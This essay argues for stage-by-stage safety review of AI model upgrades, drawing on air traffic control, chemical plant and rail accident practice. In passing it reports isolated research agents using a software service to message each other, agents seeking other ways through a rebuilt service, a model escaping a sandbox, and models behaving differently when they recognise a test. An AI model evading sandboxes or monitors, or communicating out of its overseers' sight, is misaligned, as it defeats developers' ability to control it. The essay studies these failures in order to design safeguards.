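The objection to wider duties before release is that they would slow research for little gain. The claim that they would slow research is well supported. OpenAI says that securing its research environments for Astra brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Safety researchers would lose time too, because they often work with early checkpoints and models that never refuse. Most of these versions do no harm, so most checks would find nothing.

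Competition makes strict safety duties harder to maintain. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, say publicly that it was lowering its safeguards, remain more protective than its rival and judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Even so, a company that accepts strict duties that its rivals don't has a continuing reason to relax them. A law that binds all the leading developers in a country weakens that reason, though it can't bind developers in other countries.

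The claim of little gain is less convincing, because an unreleased model can have had less safety training, be less closely watched and run on a larger scale than the product that eventually gets the full review. 日本時事新聞 gives OpenAI's three reasons for controlling research more tightly: the models have not finished their safety training, nobody reviews their huge number of actions one by one, and research can involve larger set-ups than public use does. OpenAI's example of a larger set-up is the 10,000 agents it used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow.

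The law could require a check only when a developer gives a model internet access, lets staff use it outside isolation, or removes a safeguard that an earlier approval relied on, rather than at every checkpoint. OpenAI already requires a review between research and internal use, so a legal duty at that point would add little work. It would mainly stop OpenAI from dropping the review later, since companies can change their own policies, as Anthropic did with its promise about pausing.

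On 27 June, OpenAI staff looked into an alert and let the test continue, so a duty to check would still have been too weak. A rule for such cases has to specify who may allow the work to continue and what they must show first. The veto in OpenAI's new guidelines is meant to do this.

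## How to analyse an upgrade stage by stage

Engineers in air traffic control and chemical processing examine the safety of a change separately from the safety of the finished system. Air traffic control has to keep running while engineers replace its systems, and a chemical plant has to get from a standstill to full production without releasing or igniting its chemicals. Methods from these two fields supply much of what a stage-by-stage procedure for AI would need.

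### Arguing for the switchover in air traffic control

A safety case for air traffic control can cover a service that is already running or a substantial change to it. According to EUROCONTROL's *Safety Case Development Manual* (2006), written for the body that supports air traffic management across Europe, a typical case for a change has to establish four things:

- The new concept would be safe if engineers carried it out completely and correctly.
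- The system they build meets its safety requirements.
- The migration from the old system to the new one will not endanger the service in the meantime.
- Monitoring afterwards will be good enough to show that the change is safe in practice.

All four have to be true, so excellent evidence about the finished system cannot make up for a bad switchover. The organisation making the change needs a detailed migration plan, an analysis of what could go wrong during the switchover, measures to control those risks, and a way to return to a safe state. Someone independent validates the plan and the measures.

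The finished system has to meet a numerical risk target, but EUROCONTROL does not apply it to the migration, because the service is at risk for such a short time. It asks only that the organisation reduce the migration's risk as far as reasonably practicable. Elsewhere in the manual, it warns that this standard is rarely adequate by itself, since a risk can be as low as is practicable and still be higher than before.

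EASA's *Annex IV to ED Decision 2017/001/R* (2017), guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes the changed system from the changing system and says each transition can be treated as a change in itself. Even training can create an intermediate state. Air traffic controllers who have learned to use a new display may start to expect alerts in the new form while they are still working with the old one.

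Safety cases have weaknesses too. Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson observe in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* that most guidance concentrates on the design stage and that current practice handles operation much less well. Safety cases can also take a lot of work. *Assessment of Change Safety Cases*, the guide to assessing them from Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, is 208 pages long, and the CAA acknowledges that the guidance may look too onerous for some changes.

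### Managing change in chemical plants

American rules require operators of hazardous chemical processes to consider five things before they make a change: its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change needs to last, and who must authorise it (J. J. Keller, *Management of change*, 2024). The only exception is a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a valve for an identical one. A new checkpoint would almost never qualify, even if it had the same name and size as the old one.

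Temporary changes go through the same process. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, says in *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent without a time limit. It says a checklist may be enough to review a minor change that everyone understands, while a complex change may need a full hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

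A plant also needs a safety review before it starts up again. In August 2008, Bayer CropScience restarted a pesticide unit in West Virginia after a long shutdown to upgrade its control system and replace a pressure vessel. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the company had not applied its standard pre-startup review to the new control system. It had not tested and calibrated the equipment, or trained the operators adequately. A chemical reaction ran out of control, the vessel exploded, and two people died.

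### How dangerous is start-up?

Safety bodies agree that start-up is hazardous, and EPA's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) calls it "a particularly vulnerable time". But the accident figures vary widely. The CSB cites an industry guideline which says that incidents happen five times more often during start-up than in normal operation, and a 2010 study that attributes half of refinery incidents to start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. AIChE (2005), the American chemical engineers' institute, reports that of 38 major incidents the CSB had investigated since 1998, only three (8%) happened while continuous equipment was starting up. Those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170.

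The figures cover different things. The 8% leaves out batch processes, while the 50% includes much more than start-up. The "five times" figure comes from a 1995 guideline that relied on a 1992 list of large property losses.

None of these shares gives the risk per hour, which also depends on how long plants spend starting up. If start-up takes a fraction f of the time and the hourly risk is r times as high as in normal operation, its share of all incidents is

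rf / (rf + 1 − f)

Suppose plants spend 2% of their time starting up. A share of 8% would then mean the hourly risk during start-up was about four times the normal level, and a share of 50% would mean it was 49 times. Even at the lowest figure, start-up appears riskier than normal operation, but how much riskier is very uncertain.

The explanations are more useful to AI developers than the percentages. CCPS's *Startup Hazards* (2005) attributes startup accidents to inexact instructions, lack of practice, equipment in unusual positions, and pressure to get the plant running again. Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations* adds that operators and their procedures are often the main protection against an accident during these operations. An AI company that replaces its models every few months could have all of these problems.

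### A proposed procedure

The seven steps below are a proposal for analysing AI upgrades. They combine practices from air traffic control, chemical plants, temporary works and network updates, and nobody has tested the combination on an AI upgrade.

1. List every component that changes, and every component that those changes could affect.
2. Write down each state the upgrade could pass through, including failed and half-reversed steps.
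3. State which safeguards each state needs.
4. Choose an order that keeps those safeguards in place throughout, or add a temporary safeguard.
5. Have someone independent check each stage, in proportion to the harm it could do.
6. Set hold points, with criteria for stopping.
7. Control the removal of every temporary measure.

### Listing the components and states

In EASA's method for the first step, the analyst starts with the components that will change and adds any others whose behaviour these could directly affect. Each later round adds components that interact with those already on the list, including indirectly through their surroundings. The analyst stops when a round adds nothing new.

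If a company replaces the model behind its coding agents, for example, the first round would add the monitor that reads the agents' reasoning to the list. The second would add the staff who answer the monitor's alerts, because a new model might trigger many more alerts. Indirect interactions are the easiest to miss. At OpenAI, isolated agents used the service that supplied their software to post messages to each other. This method would have put that service on the list, but someone would still have had to realise that agents could use it to communicate.

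Four changes made one at a time produce three intermediate states if everything works. Each change could also stall halfway, which adds four more. Reversing the changes could take the system back through all seven, but with files, messages and credentials that were not there the first time, so the analyst has up to 14 states to consider.

A failed step can leave a hazard behind. In March 2001, mechanical trouble during an attempt to start a production unit at a BP Amoco plastics plant in Georgia sent an unusually large amount of partly reacted plastic into a waste tank. The plastic gave off gas as it decomposed, and some of the plastic hardened and blocked the vent. Twelve hours later, according to the CSB, workers were opening the tank when the cover blew off and the hot plastic killed three of them.

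States in which nothing is supposed to happen belong on the list too. In October 2002, a distillation column in Mississippi exploded and injured three workers after it had been shut down for five weeks. Staff thought it was isolated, but steam was leaking through closed valves and heating chemicals left inside. The AI equivalents might be a paused agent whose credentials still work, or a checkpoint that everyone believes has been shut down.

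### Choosing safeguards and an order

A useful entry for the third step is specific enough to test before the stage begins. "The monitor reads every tool call by this checkpoint, and a named engineer can stop the run within five minutes" meets that standard, while "Appropriate monitoring is in place" is too vague. The evidence also has to come from the right version. EUROCONTROL requires evidence about the correct configuration of the system, and for AI that means the exact checkpoint, tools and prompt in use. A test of last month's checkpoint may be the best evidence available, but the record should show its age.

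With these entries, the analyst can look for an order that avoids every unsafe state, as in the earlier example with three changes. If no such order exists, the analyst can interrupt the service or add a temporary safeguard. The safeguard is a new component, so the analyst adds it to the list and repeats the first two steps.

The list of states could become unmanageable, but one check can often cover several states. If a sandbox has withstood attacks by the strongest model with all other safeguards off, a developer testing weaker models in it may only need to confirm that the sandbox hasn't changed. This shortcut works only for the safeguard tested. A monitor that works well on the strongest model's reasoning may miss something that a weaker model expresses differently.

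### Who checks, and when to stop

BS 5975 requires more independent checkers for more complex designs, and AI developers could likewise require them for stages that could do more harm. A colleague could check a stage whose effects stay inside the company and are easy to undo. If a stage could harm outsiders, the checker should come from a team that had no part in planning it. An outside organisation should check any stage that could cause widespread or irreversible harm.

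The size or length of the change is a poor basis for this decision, since Knight Capital's failure involved just one missed server. The checker should also look for states missing from the list, because the Miami bridge's reviewer was independent and still did not analyse the construction stages.

Planners should set the criteria for each hold point before the stage begins. For example, the stage might have to stop if it exceeds a set number of sessions, if the monitor misses a staged attack, or if nobody has explained an alert within 30 minutes. The CSB similarly recommends that workers opening equipment after a shutdown stop and refer the decision to more senior managers if they cannot verify that it is safe. Under OpenAI's newer rule for its most serious alerts, uncertainty is also a reason to stop.

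Pausing a rollout helps only if the system can safely remain in the state where it pauses. If half the agents are unmonitored at that point, they stay unmonitored for as long as the pause lasts. Planners should therefore place hold points at states that would be acceptable for weeks, and make sure that each stage between them can be finished or reversed quickly.

### Removing temporary measures

In August 2017, contractors were modifying the signalling at London Waterloo station in stages. They tested it with a "test desk", which simulated signals from equipment such as points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. The signalling design had changed after the test desk was designed, which caused a problem during testing. RAIB's official investigation report, *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), found that staff worked around the problem by adding wiring without following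 the safeguards in the testing standards.

The wiring was still there when the line reopened at 04:42 on 15 August. An hour later, a departing passenger train ran onto the wrong track and hit a stationary engineering train at 13 miles per hour. Nobody reported an injury. The points were lying about halfway between their two positions, but because of the wiring, both the signaller's panel and the driver's signal indicated that they were correctly set.

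Two trains had already passed over the points that morning without any sign of trouble. They were travelling in the other direction, so their wheels could push the rails towards the correct position. Their passage was no evidence that a departing train would be safe. Similarly, a trial of an AI system may go well because it did not include the kind of session that causes harm.

The project had also planned to protect against error by securing the points in the correct position, but nobody did this. Responsibility for the test equipment was also unclear. According to RAIB, Network Rail's project engineer noticed that no process existed for keeping the test desk up to date with the design. The engineer responsible for the signalling design replied that any issues would be for the tester in charge. Several people knew about the risk, but none took steps to control it.

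Even in an industry with strict rules, people can forget why the rules exist. The investigators saw similarities with the 1988 accident at Clapham Junction, which also involved poor signalling work. According to RAIB, that accident killed 35 people and injured 484.

A developer could keep a register of temporary measures that lists an owner, an expiry date and a condition for removal for each one. The register would need to include temporary access, such as a test credential, which becomes dangerous if it is left in place too long. It would also need to include temporary protections, such as an extra monitor, because removing them too soon is dangerous.

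The check after removing a temporary measure should use evidence that the measure could not have affected. At Waterloo, someone needed to inspect the points directly because the temporary wiring had made the panel unreliable. After withdrawing a test credential, an AI developer should try to use it and confirm that it fails, since a dashboard might show only that somebody requested the withdrawal.

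### A five-day stage and a year of normal use

A short upgrade stage can carry more risk than a year of normal use. In a made-up example, a company's AI system handles 10,000 sessions a day, or 3.65 million a year, and one session in 100 million causes serious harm. During an upgrade, the company runs a new model for five days before its permanent monitor is ready. The new model handles only 2,000 sessions a day, but one in 100,000 would cause serious harm.

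The expected number of incidents is the number of sessions multiplied by the harm rate, and then by the share of incidents that any added safeguard fails to stop:

| Period | Sessions | Harm rate before any temporary monitor | Share that gets past the temporary monitor | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year of normal use | 3.65 million | 1 in 100 million | No temporary monitor | 0.0365 |
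| Five-day stage | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | No temporary monitor | 0.1 |
| Five-day stage with a temporary monitor | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.01 |

Without the monitor, the five days carry 2.7 times as much risk as a whole year of running the finished system. Making the finished system perfectly safe would prevent 0.0365 expected incidents a year, while running a monitor for the five days would prevent 0.09. So the fact that a stage is short is a poor reason to relax its risk target.

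The result depends on the monitor staying on and the stage ending on time. If the monitor failed for one of the five days, the expected number of incidents would rise from 0.01 to 0.028. With the monitor working, the stage adds 0.002 expected incidents a day, so after about 18 days its total risk would match that of a year of normal use.

Severity also matters. If the new model could reach only test accounts, an incident might do a hundredth of the usual harm. The expected harm from the unmonitored stage would then equal that of 0.001 ordinary incidents, and restricting access would have reduced it by more than the monitor.

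Real developers would struggle to fill in the table. By the rule of three, they would need 300,000 independent sessions without harm to be 95% confident that the new model's harm rate was below one in 100,000. That is 30 times as many sessions as the stage contains. Confirming the rate for normal use would take 300 million sessions, or 82 years at this company's volume.

The monitor's success rate is easier to estimate, because testers can stage harmful attempts in a sealed environment. If the monitor stopped 45 of 50 attempts, the best estimate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. At the example's harm rate, that interval corresponds to 0.003 to 0.022 expected incidents. For the estimate to apply, the staged attempts would have to resemble what the model would really do, which is the hardest part to establish.

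The comparison can still help when the harm rate is unknown. A monitor that stops 90% of incidents cuts a stage's risk to a tenth, whatever the original rate was. That can be enough to choose between two plans, but it does not show that either is safe enough.

### Where the comparison with structures fails

The procedure is based on how structural engineers check each stage of construction against the loads and strength at that stage. Three features of structural engineering make that check possible, but AI models have none of them.

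**Unlike the loads on a structure, an AI model can search for weaknesses.** Loads follow known mechanics. Wet concrete weighs the same whether or not the slab beneath it is strong enough, and although wind can interact with a bridge's movement, it does not search for loose bolts. When their first attempts to get through the rebuilt service failed, OpenAI's agents tried other ways. A safeguard that has withstood ordinary use may therefore fail against a model that has a reason to get past it.

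This also affects how protections combine. If two barriers each stop 99% of attempts and fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 gets through both. But if a model finds a single flaw that defeats both barriers, the second adds no protection against it. Engineers can trace how load moves from a failed part to its neighbours, but developers may not know what weakness two safeguards share until a model finds it.

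**A short stage is no reason to use a weaker sandbox.** In construction, a short stage can justify a lower design load because a severe storm is less likely to arrive during it. The danger from a model depends more on what it can do and how many attempts it gets, and 10,000 agents running for five days do about 137 years of work in total. Stages are still worth keeping short, because a shorter stage reduces the number of attempts if everything else stays the same.

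Nobody can calculate how much effort by a given model a sandbox will withstand, as engineers can calculate the load a concrete slab will carry. Engineers test samples of the concrete and add a safety factor for the remaining uncertainty. A safety factor of 1.5 is meaningless for a sandbox because there is no unit of resistance to multiply, and one unknown flaw can reduce that resistance to almost nothing. Tests of a model are also less reliable than tests of concrete, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

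The contrast was less sharp in 1970, when the designers of the Milford Haven bridge relied on an analysis that could not predict how thin plates would buckle. Engineers learned to calculate the buckling strength of such plates through research, much of it prompted by collapses. AI developers may also develop better measurements, but they may not have them before models become much more dangerous.

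Developers can copy a checkpoint and repeat a stage thousands of times in isolation, with different tools and safeguards, to see how often it fails, which bridge builders cannot do with a half-finished span. These tests will miss anything that depends on the real environment, but they can expose a bad combination of checkpoint, tools and safeguards before it reaches live systems.

### Which steps still work without measurements

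Most of the procedure does not depend on calculating a model's strength. Its gaps are mainly in deciding which safeguards are sufficient and when the remaining risk is low enough to continue.

| Step | What a developer can do now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| List components and states | Trace the changes and their effects, as in air traffic control | A way to know that the list is complete |
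| Set safeguards for each state | Require specific protections and test them on the exact model | A measure of what the model can do and what the safeguards can withstand |
| Choose an order or add a safeguard | Avoid every combination known to be unsafe | Knowledge of dependencies that have not yet caused a problem |
| Check independently | Use a checker who did not plan the stage | A reliable estimate of the worst harm, on which the choice of checker depends |
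| Set hold points | Stop on a missed test, an unexplained alert or an overrun | A measured harm rate low enough to justify continuing |
| Remove temporary measures | Keep a register and test the system after each removal | A way to confirm that the model kept nothing harmful from the temporary state |

When a developer has no number for a risk, it can set a pass-or-fail condition instead. For example, after a model escapes from a sandbox, the developer could repair the sandbox and have the same model attack a sealed copy of it, with at least as much time and computing power as it will have in the real run. The stage would begin only if the model fails to get out. Even then, the developer would have evidence about that model and that sandbox but no probability of escape, so a monitor and a person able to stop the run also have to be in place.
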